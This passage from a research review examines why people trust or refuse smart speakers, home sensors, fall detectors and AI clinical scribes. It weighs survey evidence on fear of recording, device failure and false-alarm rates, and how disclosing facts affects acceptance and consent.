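| Sensor on wall or ceiling | To detect people's movement | 4.05 |
| Sensor on floor or under mat | To detect human movement | 3.99 |
| Door and window sensor | To detect human movement | 3.56 |
| Water-flow sensor | To understand living conditions | 3.20 |
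| Gas or smoke sensor | To understand the living environment | 2.87 |

Microphones met the most resistance, but the difference of 0.04 from cameras is tiny compared with the spread of the answers, which had a standard deviation of more than 1.6 for both sensors. The questions also gave different purposes, "biometric information" for the microphone and "human movement" for the camera. The first may sound more intrusive, so microphones might have met less resistance than cameras if both questions had given the same purpose.

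The gap between microphones and gas or smoke sensors is much larger, at almost two points. This fits the idea that people fear sensors that reveal more about them, but it also fits the usefulness view, because people know why a home might need a smoke alarm. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to offer the same benefit from different sensors, such as fall detection by microphone, camera or floor mat.

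Even the microphone's average was slightly below 5, the score for "slightly resist". Many older people who answer this way might still accept a microphone if it helped them. Participants rated the importance of information security at 4.44 out of 5 on average, the same as keeping their normal life at home unchanged. They were somewhat more willing to install sensors that would save or earn them money than sensors that would maintain their health. The survey reached only people who use the internet, so it probably missed many of the oldest people, who may feel differently.

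### What people without a smart speaker say

The trade publication Voicebot asked US adults why they didn't have a smart speaker. *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly as 1-in-3 Consumers Cite it as Reason* reports that 16% chose fear of being recorded in 2018, 23% in 2019 and 33% in 2020. The last rise followed the press reports about contractors. The article describes the 33% as a share of US adults, but the question makes sense only for people without a speaker, so the base is unclear. Respondents could choose several reasons.

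Smart speaker sales don't seem to have slowed in 2020, though Voicebot expected fear of recording to slow them and suggested that fewer people would become owners that year than in 2019. According to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), ownership among Americans aged 12 and over rose four percentage points between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, to 27%, and another six points by 2021, to 33%. The pandemic may have hidden the fear's effect, since people stuck at home had more use for a smart speaker. One of the British users in Ofcom's research bought hers during lockdown because it cost only £19.99.

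Ownership then stayed between 33% and 36% until 2025, before reaching 39% in January 2026. Other recent figures depend on who was counted:

- Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* gives 35% of US adults in February 2026.
- YouGov also gives 35% for Britain.
- The research firm Parks Associates found a smart speaker or smart display in half of US homes with internet access, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). This figure is higher partly because one device counts for the whole household.

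The long plateau doesn't show that fear has stopped the market from growing. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in worldwide shipments in 2026 and attributes this to weak demand, slow innovation, and owners keeping their speakers for longer. Many people also have phones with voice assistants that do most of what a smart speaker does.

The closest recent evidence on why people refuse comes from the research firm Circana, which asked Americans about AI on their devices in general. About a third didn't want it. Of these, nearly two thirds said they didn't need it, 59% mentioned privacy and 43% didn't want to pay more, according to PC Gamer. The percentages for lack of need and privacy add up to well over 100%, so at least a fifth of the refusers gave both reasons. Without their privacy worries, these people would still see no need for AI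 on their devices.

The wording of a question can also double the apparent importance of privacy. MediaPost's *Privacy Concerns Hamper Smart Speaker Growth* describes an older survey in which 66% of Americans who neither had nor wanted a smart speaker called privacy an important concern. This is twice Voicebot's highest figure, but agreeing that privacy is important is easier than naming recording as a reason not to buy something. The survey also left out non-owners who planned to buy a speaker, who were probably less worried. *6 Reasons Consumers Don’t Own Smart Speakers, and Which Ones Matter* (2019) describes another older survey, of non-owners who did want a speaker, in which 53% mentioned price and 37% said they didn't need one.

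### Why reasons, intentions and purchases disagree

A stated reason for not buying a device shows that someone has a worry, but not that they would buy the device if the worry were gone. People who hardly thought about the decision may also cite privacy because it sounds more respectable than saying they never got round to buying one.

Stated intentions are unreliable because saying yes to a device doesn't commit anyone to using it. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people, most of them in one Pakistani city, about an assistant that would listen to conversations with consent and remember them. Forty-six had at least slight privacy concerns, but 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked if they would accept one, so at least 28 were both concerned and open to the idea. The researchers warn that such answers are a poor guide to whether people would keep using a device that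 recorded them all day.

Purchases involve real money, but they also depend on discounts, habit and other people. Around a quarter of the users in Ofcom's forum had received their smart speaker as a gift or free with something else, rather than deciding to get one. In the American interviews, six users said they would not have bought theirs at full price.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by making people spend money on privacy. Emami-Naeini and colleagues did this in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), using labels that described how internet-connected devices handled security and data. The 180 online participants, who had a financial incentive to state honestly what they would pay, offered significantly more for devices whose labels showed better practices. The largest premium was for storing data in the cloud without identifying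 the user. But these premiums don't show how many people would refuse every device with a microphone.

Surveys of owners have a more basic problem because they leave out the people most affected by fear, those who decided against owning a device. These surveys can therefore understate how far fear lowers adoption.

| Invented example | Afraid of recording | Not afraid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a smart speaker | 10 | 25 | 35 |
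| Do not own one | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 fear being recorded, and 10 of them own a smart speaker, compared with 25 of the other 60. A survey of only the 35 owners would underestimate how common the fear is, at 29% instead of 40%, and a survey of only the 65 non-owners would overestimate it, at 46%. Counting all 30 frightened non-owners as lost customers would exaggerate the effect of fear, because most of them would probably not have bought a speaker anyway. If the fear disappeared and the 40 frightened people bought speakers at the same rate as everyone else, about 17 of them would own one instead of 10. Fear would therefore have lowered ownership in the whole group by about seven percentage points.

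Even this calculation assumes that people who fear being recorded would otherwise want smart speakers as much as others do. If they are less interested in gadgets to begin with, the effect of fear is smaller than calculated. It could be larger if fear also discourages the people they live with.

The survey figures give only a rough upper limit on how far fear of recording lowers adoption. If Voicebot's 33% refers to non-owners, about 24% of Americans in 2020 lacked a smart speaker and gave recording as a reason. The share who would have bought one without that fear must have been smaller, since many had other reasons too, but these surveys don't show how much smaller.

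Owners and non-owners share some worries almost equally. In an older US survey reported by YouGov, 57% of non-owners and 58% of owners thought hackers could use a smart speaker to access their information. But *Privacy and smart speakers* cites a survey of 1,160 people in which users of voice assistants were less concerned about privacy in general than non-users. This could mean that concerned people avoid the devices, or that people stop worrying once they have one and nothing bad happens.

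### Whether false beliefs cause refusal

Researchers know much less about whether mistaken beliefs lead people to refuse devices. Most surveys measure whether people are concerned about recording, and that concern may or may not rest on a misconception. For example, someone who correctly understands that a smart speaker uploads speech when triggered by accident may refuse one for that reason alone.

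The American interviews suggest that falsely believing a smart speaker records everything is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusing one. Two non-users trusted companies to record only commands but refused because someone might hack the speaker. One owner assumed that his speaker was "just recording everything" and kept it anyway.

Uncertainty may matter more than any definite mistake. Several of the non-users were uncomfortable because they didn't know when a smart speaker was recording. A woman in Ofcom's trial had worried that the speaker listened to conversations, but said she didn't know enough to tell "whether that's an active worry or not". Information might help people like her, though perhaps not the American non-user who said that seeing the list of stored recordings would be nice but "wouldn't change my mind".

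The clearest case of a false belief leading people to refuse a device is the fear of radiation in the Singapore study of home monitoring. Nobody has shown as directly that people refuse smart speakers because they believe the speakers record everything. To show that, researchers would have to correct the belief for a random half of a group of non-owners and see whether more people in that half got a speaker than in the other half.

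Misconceptions can also raise adoption. One British owner did not learn that her speaker stored recordings until she took part in Ofcom's research. Some false beliefs that keep people from buying are unrelated to privacy. Many non-users in the study had little idea what a smart speaker could do, and one was surprised to learn that it played music.

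## How malfunctions and false alarms affect trust

People also distrust sensing devices because they expect them to break down or get things wrong. For *Trust in the smart home* (2020), Cannizzaro, Procter and colleagues surveyed 2,101 British adults in 2018 and asked whether they would "fully trust smart home devices not to fail". On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), the average answer was 3.37, slightly on the distrustful side. People aged 65 and over, the most likely users of fall detectors, averaged 3.54.

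### Four kinds of failure

A device can miss an event, raise a false alarm, mishear a command or stop working. A missed fall can do the most harm. False alarms waste relatives' time, and frequent ones may make relatives respond more slowly to later alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

A misheard command or a wrong answer usually wastes only a few seconds, but it can waste more. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures from American users. One user asked when a Taco Bell closed, was told 1am, and drove there to find it had shut at 11.30pm.

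A device with a flat battery or no wifi misses everything, yet it can look exactly like a working device in a house where nothing is happening. The Austrian woman who liked to see her motion sensor flash on the stairs could tell from the flash that it was working.

### A month of errors in 15 homes

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon Echo Dots in 15 homes, where 19 people aged 66 to 94 used them for four weeks. Beside each speaker was a recorder that started when the Echo's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went out. The recorder captured failures that Amazon's logs leave out, as well as people's reactions. (In one home the recorder itself failed, and the researchers lost the audio.)

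Of 2,552 exchanges with Alexa, 632 failed, or about one in four.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share that drew a spoken reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa misunderstood what the person wanted | 204 | 18% |
| Alexa could not do what the person asked | 130 | 15% |
| Alexa did not pick up the request | 69 | 4% |
| Alexa heard the request but did not respond | 57 | 0% |
| The person used the wrong wake word, such as "Alexis" | 49 | 8% |
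| Alexa transcribed the wrong words | 40 | 20% |
| Alexa heard only part of the request | 29 | 21% |
| Alexa activated by accident | 15 | 40% |
| Other | 39 | 10% |

In the two largest groups of failed exchanges, Alexa had recognized the words correctly, so better speech recognition would not have helped. Of 88 failed exchanges about reminders, 69 happened when someone was trying to silence a ringing reminder. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa generally responded only to fixed commands such as "Stop".

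The failure rate didn't improve with practice either, staying between 20% and 30% throughout the four weeks. Even so, 12 of the 15 households chose to keep the speaker at the end instead of taking $50. They may have valued what it did well, since Alexa handled 90% of timer requests successfully but only 57% of general questions. The study doesn't show how long they kept using it.

Halfway through the study, the researchers added a version of Alexa that passed questions to ChatGPT. About 31% of those exchanges failed, compared with about 43% of ordinary questions, but only a few participants tried it, for a total of 64 exchanges. Most of the remaining errors came from the Alexa software around ChatGPT, and a better language model wouldn't fix problems such as the speaker cutting off a question.

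Other research suggests that such failure rates aren't limited to older people. Seymour and Such cite a study of Alexa logs by Sciuto and colleagues, in which 26% of requests quickly followed another, a typical sign that the earlier one had failed. Of the remaining activations, 9.6% were misfires or requests that Alexa couldn't process. Together these make up about a third of all activations. This is a rough estimate of failures, because someone who says "louder" twice may want more volume, and logs can omit requests that the device never detected.

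Averages also hide large differences between users. Seymour and colleagues point out that voice assistants disproportionately fail people with speech, language or hearing difficulties. A speaker that works well for the rest of the family may therefore be useless to someone who has had a stroke.

### Which failures people forgive

Baughan and colleagues also asked 268 American users to imagine 12 kinds of failure. After each one, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the assistant could respond accurately (competence) and that its design served its users (benevolence).

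| Failure | Competence | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Misread an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Activated by accident | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Activated too late | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Gave wrong information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Ignored the wake word | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Kept listening too long | 38.5 | 47.0 |

People tended to blame themselves when their requests were ambiguous. They forgave accidental triggers because these didn't stop them from doing anything. Trust fell much more when an assistant failed to respond to its wake word, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to set a lenient activation threshold.

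These ratings are weak evidence about fear of recording, because the researchers didn't ask about it. Participants also imagined triggers they would notice, such as an assistant offering help when someone asked a colleague to share a screen. Five of the six researchers worked at Google, and the sixth was an intern there.

In separate interviews with 12 users, Baughan and colleagues found that people often stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, then tried again later. One participant whose assistant sometimes picked the wrong contact made the next few calls by hand. Easy tasks such as playing music helped rebuild trust in the meantime.

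### When a fault is also a recording

An accidental trigger is both a malfunction and an unwanted recording. If an Echo lights up during a private conversation, its owner can't tell from the light whether the software misheard a word or Amazon recorded on purpose. Seymour and Such argue that frequent failures make it easy to believe reports of assistants recording conversations and sending them to other people. At least one such report, about an Echo that sent a conversation to a contact, was true.

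Baughan and colleagues' ratings suggest that people may judge accidental triggers in both ways. Among the 12 failures, accidental triggers did the second least damage to trust in the assistant's competence and benevolence, but the sixth least to trust in its integrity. This difference is weak evidence because the middle scores were close together. The researchers also measured integrity by asking whether the assistant would avoid harming its users, not whether its maker kept promises.

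Cannizzaro and colleagues give stronger evidence that fear of failure and fear of intrusion go together. Their survey included eight statements about trust, covering reliability, data use, privacy breaches and security incidents. They applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying attitudes to explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation. The researchers kept the four statements most closely tied to it and named the result "incident anxiety". People scored high on it if they:

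- thought a security incident, such as burglary or fraud, was likely
- thought a privacy breach was likely
- disagreed that a security incident would have little impact
- disagreed that they would fully trust the devices not to fail.

Incident anxiety, by definition, includes low trust in competence. Each one-point rise in incident anxiety multiplied the odds that people were unwilling to use smart home devices by 1.54. If 20% of a group were unwilling, a one-point rise would increase that share to about 28%. Seymour and Such later found the same factor among voice assistant owners.

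A second factor in the survey scored 0.98, just short of the usual cut-off, which the researchers set at more than 1. Some people may well separate bad engineering from bad intentions, so the survey doesn't establish that people see only one danger. It also can't show whether malfunctions make people suspicious or whether people who are already suspicious expect malfunctions.

### Why most alarms can be false

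A detector can be extremely accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises the alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older man falls once a month. His detector catches 95% of falls and also raises six false alarms a month. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms / all alarms = 0.95 / (0.95 + 6) = 14%

or about one in seven. As with a wake-word detector, nearly all of its judgements are right, but the man's daughter doesn't see those. She sees seven alarms, six of them false.

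A new fall detection model that halves false alarms would be a big improvement for the engineers, but three out of four alarms could still be false. That share would be much higher for someone who rarely falls.

| Invented example | Six false alarms a month | Three false alarms a month |
|---|---|---|
| One fall a month | 1 alarm in 7 is real | 1 in 4 |
| One fall a year | 1 in 77 | 1 in 39 |

If the detector caught every fall by the man who falls once a month but still raised six false alarms a month, the share of real alarms would rise only from 13.7% to 14.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise fewer than one false alarm a month.

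The detector can still be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If each check takes the daughter 20 minutes, she spends just under two and a half hours for every fall it catches, and she may think that's well worth it. She could also phone before driving over. But someone who took "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of alarms would be real would feel misled after the first week.

### Gunshot alerts in New York

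Gunshot detection is useful for studying false alarms because police forces record what officers find when they answer an alert, while families rarely keep count of false fall alarms. ShotSpotter, which many American cities have used, uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood to detect gunfire. Company staff review suspicious sounds, usually within a minute, and alert the police if they think they hear a shot.

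In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts of possible shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and found 47 unfounded (5%), for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Officers spent about 427 hours investigating alerts that they didn't confirm. In the other months audited, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

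The police objected that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false, since someone can fire a gun without leaving evidence or a witness. The objection is fair, because based on the June figures, anywhere from 13% to 95% of the alerts could have been real gunfire. But that uncertainty also meant the police couldn't know how far to trust the system, and they didn't track whether later evidence confirmed an alert.

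ShotSpotter nevertheless met its contractual target of 90% in most of the city, because false alarms did not lower its score. The score was the number of alerts, whether true or false, divided by the number of alerts plus the shootings that the system had missed or wrongly dismissed. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts and 30 such shootings, for a score of 78% (105 / 135). Another 165 alerts, all for fireworks, would have raised the score to 90% (270 / 300). The New York City Comptroller's office complains in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company "no incentive" to correct false positives.

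The alerts did have benefits. Officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call about outdoor shots, and nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. The police argued that the real time saving was larger, because people may hesitate before they call.

Chicago's figures were similar. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that police found evidence of a gun crime after about 4,500 of just over 50,000 alerts, or 9%. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, by ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, objects that the city's inspector general examined how police used the system, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data.

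False alarms also affected people who had never chosen the system. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology* describes evidence that the system changed how some officers perceived and dealt with people in areas with frequent alerts. Residents may also worry about what else the microphones pick up. New York University's Policing Project, which reviewed the system's privacy at the company's request, found "relatively limited privacy risks" but noted a small possibility that the sensors could capture nearby voices.

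Cities remain interested in gunshot detection technology despite poor figures. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago, but *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that in November the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay. In December, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reported that Phoenix had renewed its contract despite limited evidence that the technology is effective.

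Families may react differently from police to false alarms. Officers have to answer an alert if their department tells them to, but after several false alarms from a fall detector, a relative can stop hurrying over and the person it monitors can stop using it. The gunshot figures show how common unconfirmed alarms can be, but they don't measure how many people would give up on a fall detector because of them.

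### Trust that matches reliability

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), an influential paper on how people rely on machines, Lee and See argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, or trust that matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little reject it even when it would help them.

Calibrated trust in the invented fall detector means treating alarms and silence differently. An alarm is probably false but worth checking. Silence usually means that no one has fallen, but the detector misses one fall in 20, or about one every 20 months for a man who falls monthly. His daughter would be wrong to ignore the alarms or to stop visiting because he has the detector.

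Trust that matches a device's reliability also varies by task, since an Echo can set timers reliably but answer questions poorly. Many people seem to understand this. In a small survey of 88 users by Baughan and colleagues, people who had read about a failure trusted the assistant most to play music, less to text a colleague and least to transfer money. But this ranking may reflect how serious a mistake would be more than how likely it is.

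Devices could help preserve trust by admitting their mistakes. Baughan and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmood and others in which an assistant made errors during simulated online shopping. Participants thought it more intelligent and likeable when it accepted the blame and apologised than when it blamed something else. In another experiment they cite, by Cuadra and others, people thought much better of an assistant that corrected its own mistakes, but worse of one that tried to correct something it had got right. An assistant therefore has to detect its errors before it can usefully admit them. In the 15 homes, Alexa began a repair after fewer than 5% of its errors, although people recognised about 80% of the breakdowns.

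Neither experiment shows that admitting mistakes produces trust that matches a device's reliability. An apology can make people like an assistant more without telling them how often it fails. Openness about reliability may instead lower trust, as Seymour and Such found when they told owners about possible faults. That would be an improvement for someone who had trusted the device too much.

The figures a company discloses also matter. The daughter can't work out from "catches 95% of falls" how likely an alarm is to be real, even if the claim is true. She would learn more from the number of false alarms to expect each month and from a regular signal that the detector is still working.

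## Whether explaining a device raises or lowers trust

Many people who distrust a sensing device don't know what it does, so researchers often advise designers to explain it. In *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a study of young people who use voice assistants, for example, one participant asked how anyone could know that "they're not still recording you". The study recommends explaining during setup how an assistant processes speech, and stating in plain language how long the company keeps it.

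Explaining a device is a good way to build trust if people fear something that isn't true. But an honest explanation of a smart speaker has to include accidental triggers and stored recordings, which some owners have never heard of. The effect on their trust probably depends on which facts they learn and what they believed before.

### Twenty-four descriptions of a voice assistant

Seymour and Such tested this in a survey of British voice-assistant owners, analysing 1,290 responses. Each participant read one of 24 descriptions of a fictional person's voice assistant. The assistant worked offline, used its maker's online services, or also used other companies' apps. For each version, the researchers wrote eight explanations. All eight described how the assistant handled a command, and seven added facts about one or more of reliability, privacy and security.

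The reliability text warned that similar-sounding words could lead to the assistant "accidentally recording conversations and trying to interpret them as commands". The privacy text for an online assistant said that the provider stored recordings, which were "used to personalise skills and improve speech recognition algorithms".

Participants then rated several statements on a seven-point scale, including that they would "fully trust the voice assistant not to fail". Seymour and Such reversed the scores for this statement so that a higher number meant more doubt about the assistant's competence. People who had read the reliability text scored 0.81 points higher on doubt than those who had read the privacy text.

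Both groups had received extra facts, so this difference alone doesn't show whether the privacy text reassured people or the reliability text worried them. To find out, we need to compare each group with the people who read only the basic description. Seymour and Such list only the statistically significant differences, but we can calculate the others by subtraction.

| Facts added to the basic description | Doubts about competence, compared with the privacy text alone |
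|---|---|
| Privacy | 0 |
| Privacy and security | +0.31 |
| None | +0.32 |
| Security | +0.66 |
| Reliability, privacy and security | +0.67 |
| Reliability | +0.81 |
| Reliability and privacy | +0.84 |
| Reliability and security | +0.85 |

The basic description falls between the two texts, 0.32 points above the privacy text and 0.49 below the reliability text. Neither difference was statistically significant under a test that corrected for 28 comparisons and detected only gaps of more than about half a point. The study therefore doesn't show that the privacy text was better than no privacy information.

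Participants also rated a privacy breach as 0.66 points less likely after the privacy text than after the reliability text, but not significantly less likely than after the basic description. These results show only that people worried less after reading about privacy than after reading about faults or security. Seymour and Such go further and conclude that privacy explanations relieve privacy concerns, which may be true.

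The evidence that admitting faults lowers trust is stronger. People who read both the reliability and the privacy facts had doubts 0.84 points higher than people who read the privacy facts alone, and this difference easily passed the test. Adding the privacy facts to the reliability text changed doubts by only 0.03 points, so a company can't count on a paragraph about privacy to make up for admitting faults.

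Some of the lost trust shows only that participants understood the warning about faults. But when asked to explain the assistant in their own words, several also wrote that they would hesitate to use it, even though it worked much like the assistants they already owned. One wrote, "I wouldn't be comfortable using this personally."

The two texts also differed in tone, since the reliability text described faults while the privacy text mostly described routine storage. The example that Seymour and Such published doesn't mention that employees might listen to recordings, a possibility that might have worried people as much as the faults did. About a third of participants read about an offline assistant, for which the privacy facts were favorable. However, the explanations' effect on doubts about competence didn't differ significantly between online and offline assistants.

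None of the explanations significantly changed trust in the manufacturer's benevolence or integrity. The brand of assistant participants already owned made more difference. The descriptions did not name a manufacturer, so participants probably relied on their opinion of a company they knew.

An earlier paper, *What's up with Privacy?* (Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati, 2017), surveyed 51 science and engineering students about how concerned they were about privacy, and then about whether they knew that voice assistants were always on and listening. About ten didn't know. When the researchers told these students and asked again about their concern, roughly half were more concerned, with some scores rising from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale. That is only about five people, and asking the same question twice may have suggested that they should change their answer. But most of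 the students already owned an Echo, and those who became more concerned also hadn't known that they could mute its microphone.

### Showing owners their devices' traffic

In the study by Khatun and colleagues, 35 owners answered a survey before and after spending at least five minutes looking through a report of their own devices' traffic. Another 117 people completed only the first survey. Their answers were similar to those of the 35 owners, but some may have dropped out because of what they saw.

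In a second study, 132 American adults each named a smart speaker, television or camera they used. They watched a progress bar with the message "Analyzing your network data" and then saw a made-up report on their device. In about half the reports, the device sent 90 KB to advertising companies, and in the rest it sent 1.2 MB, about 13 times as much. The traffic to the manufacturer was the same in both versions. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards, and nobody withdrew their answers.

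Khatun and colleagues based both studies on expectation-confirmation theory, which predicts that people keep using a product if it meets their expectations. They measured how strongly each step in this process was linked to the next. In the table, 0.41 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure were, on average, 0.41 standard deviations higher on the second.

| Link | Own traffic (35 people) | Simulated report (132 people) |
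|---|---|---|
| Trust beforehand and confirmed expectations | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Confirmed expectations and satisfaction | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction and intention to keep using the device | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| What predicted willingness to block traffic | Low satisfaction | Concern about data collection |

People who had trusted their devices were more likely to find their expectations confirmed, and people whose expectations were confirmed were more satisfied. "Satisfaction" here means only that the benefits of the device made up for the risks of giving away information. More satisfied people were more likely to plan to keep using the device. Confirmed expectations had no significant direct link with continued use in either study, so they seem to matter because they help people decide the device is worth having.

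The reports also let people mark traffic they would like to block. People who saw their own traffic were more willing to block some of it if they were less satisfied. In the simulated study, satisfaction made no significant difference, and the best predictor was how much people already disliked companies collecting their data. Khatun and colleagues suggest that blocking may have felt more serious to people looking at their own devices, because it could stop something from working. But the two studies also recruited different kinds of people, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

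Khatun and colleagues' results don't support their claim that their reports damaged satisfaction. The first study measured satisfaction only after people had seen the report. The second measured it before and after, but the published analysis compares heavy with light advertising traffic and doesn't report the average change. A thirteenfold difference in advertising traffic had no significant overall effect on satisfaction or on plans to keep the device.

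The participants' comments suggest why. About 60% of each group said that the report matched their expectations, but they meant different things by it. Sixteen people in the light-traffic group had expected worse, compared with four in the heavy-traffic group. Eleven people in the heavy-traffic group treated the traffic as normal or unavoidable, compared with four in the light-traffic group. One of these participants wrote that all smart devices are "using and abusing our data". A report of heavy advertising traffic wouldn't shock this person much, but it wouldn't make them trust the device either.

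However, 12 of the 65 people in the heavy-traffic group and 7 of the 65 in the light-traffic group reacted with distrust. One had "no idea why my Echo would be transferring so much", and the report gave no reason. This kind of explanation can make people suspicious without giving them a way to check whether their suspicion is justified.

### An anger detector in six homes

A researcher who wants to put a microphone in someone's home has to explain the device before that person agrees. *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (Gao, Jabbour et al., 2022) describes a system for people caring for a relative with dementia. A microphone listened constantly, and software cut the sound into five-second clips. The software discarded clips without speech, identified whether the speaker was the carer or the patient, and checked for signs of anger or a quarrel.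 The carer could then receive advice on a phone, such as taking a few deep breaths. Six households each had the system for four months.

The team told potential participants that they could set the system's hours and turn it off at any time, for example when a visitor came. The team also said that it would record only the carer and the patient, and only the prosody of their speech (features such as rhythm and pitch), not their words. They used a graph and tables to explain prosody.

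Sixty-eight potential participants didn't join, and 17 of them (25%) gave privacy as the reason. The share is 34% if we exclude the 15 who never replied to the team's call for screening and the three who weren't eligible. The researchers write that some people began to think about privacy only when they learned the system would listen for anger.

Gao and colleagues credit their privacy measures with limiting refusals over privacy to 25% of the people who didn't join. But they didn't offer anyone a system without the measures, so they can't tell how many more people would have refused it.

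One patient with dementia feared that the equipment was listening outside its set hours, so he pulled out its power wires, a physical control he could check for himself. The team responded by showing the household logs of when voice samples were saved, all within the agreed hours, and graphs of loudness that contained no words. They also showed that there were no files with transcripts of conversations.

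The times came from the system the man distrusted, so they were an answer to his question only if he believed them. In a survey after the four months, five of the six households, all but his, said that the team had dealt with their privacy concerns.

The promise not to record what people said is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The team kept raw audio files in cloud storage, and five people listened to saved clips of the participants' voices and labelled the emotions in them. The system also used a Google transcription service to detect speech. An ethics board had approved the labellers, and the team may have told participants about them separately. But the paper doesn't explain how the team could promise to record only prosody while saving clips that let listeners hear what participants said, even without a transcript.

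The households' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the explanation worked, because they may have been satisfied with a description that was wrong about what people worry about most.

### Consent to AI note-taking in clinics

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Patients have to decide whether to allow it, often within a minute or two, and the doctor decides how much to tell them.

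*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with AI documentation tools. When the patients received basic information about the technology, 84 (81.6%) consented. When they received details of the AI's features, how it stored data and which companies were involved, 57 (55.3%) consented, so at least 27 people changed from yes to no.

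The survey partly used hypothetical scenarios, and a patient in the middle of an appointment might answer differently. The researchers also didn't randomly assign patients to the shorter or longer information. Some patients may have changed their answers because a second question made them suspect a problem. And the longer version added several facts at once, so the result doesn't show which ones put people off. A company's involvement probably contributed, since 61 of the patients didn't want the scribe's maker to have their data.

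In practice, refusals can be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from the American health care group Kaiser Permanente that found fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes. According to the American Medical Association article *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, Kaiser's Northern California doctors offered patients a one-page handout, put up posters, and asked for consent before using the scribe.

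The low refusal rate may mean that most patients are comfortable with the technology once they encounter it. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, a 2026 evaluation in which most respondents were 70 or older, found that most patients who had experienced a scribe thought it was helpful and wanted it at future visits. But the survey had no questions about privacy or trust, and satisfied patients may have been more likely to respond.

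Patients may also agree because refusing is awkward. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York doctors asked. Another thought that "the asking in itself causes suspicion". If so, even a short explanation could lower trust.

The doctors didn't always know enough to explain the scribe properly. Many were unsure how the company stored or protected the recordings. One felt uncomfortable after learning from the product team that the company would keep the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve its software. Fuller information can evidently worry doctors as well as patients.

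A good explanation may reassure patients partly because of who gives it. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed 55 patients at an English fracture clinic. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in doctors to use the technology properly at 3.67 on average, and their trust in the health system to protect their data at 3.35. Most (59%) thought the clinician should explain how the AI was used. A patient who then agrees to its use may be trusting the doctor more than the explanation, although the doctor has little control over what the software company does with the recording.

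### When the facts reassure and when they alarm

People feel better when the facts are less bad than they had feared. People who expected more advertising traffic than they saw were reassured. Someone who mistakes a motion sensor for a camera could also be reassured by learning what it is, although the older people in Singapore who worried that others would judge their naps also needed to know what the sensors were for.

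Facts are more likely to alarm people who had never considered the problem. There was little fear to relieve among the students who hadn't known that assistants were always listening, or the patients who hadn't thought about a software company keeping their recordings. The sentence "The speaker sends audio only after it detects its wake word" could therefore reassure someone who thought the speaker uploaded everything, but worry someone who thought all processing happened inside it.

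It may also matter whether people can act on what they learn. Seymour and Such warn that people can feel trapped when they hear about a risk they cannot reduce. An explanation of accidental triggers could come with instructions for muting the microphone or deleting recordings, and a clinic could make it easy to refuse the scribe. Offering such choices seems sensible, but none of these studies compared the same explanation with and without one.

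### Honest disclosure when it lowers acceptance

If fuller information makes people less willing to accept a device, a company has a reason to keep its explanation short. But people who agree only because they don't know what happens to their recordings haven't really agreed to it. In the New York survey, at least 96% of patients said it was important to their decision to know how the scribe used the audio, where it went and who had access to it. More of them consented with the shorter explanation because it left out much of what they wanted to know.

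Doctors are expected to tell patients about the important risks of a treatment even if some will then refuse it, because the decision belongs to the patient. The maker of a smart speaker doesn't have a doctor's duties, but the same basic reason applies when a device records people at home, especially since the company knows what it does with the recordings and the owner has no good way to find out.

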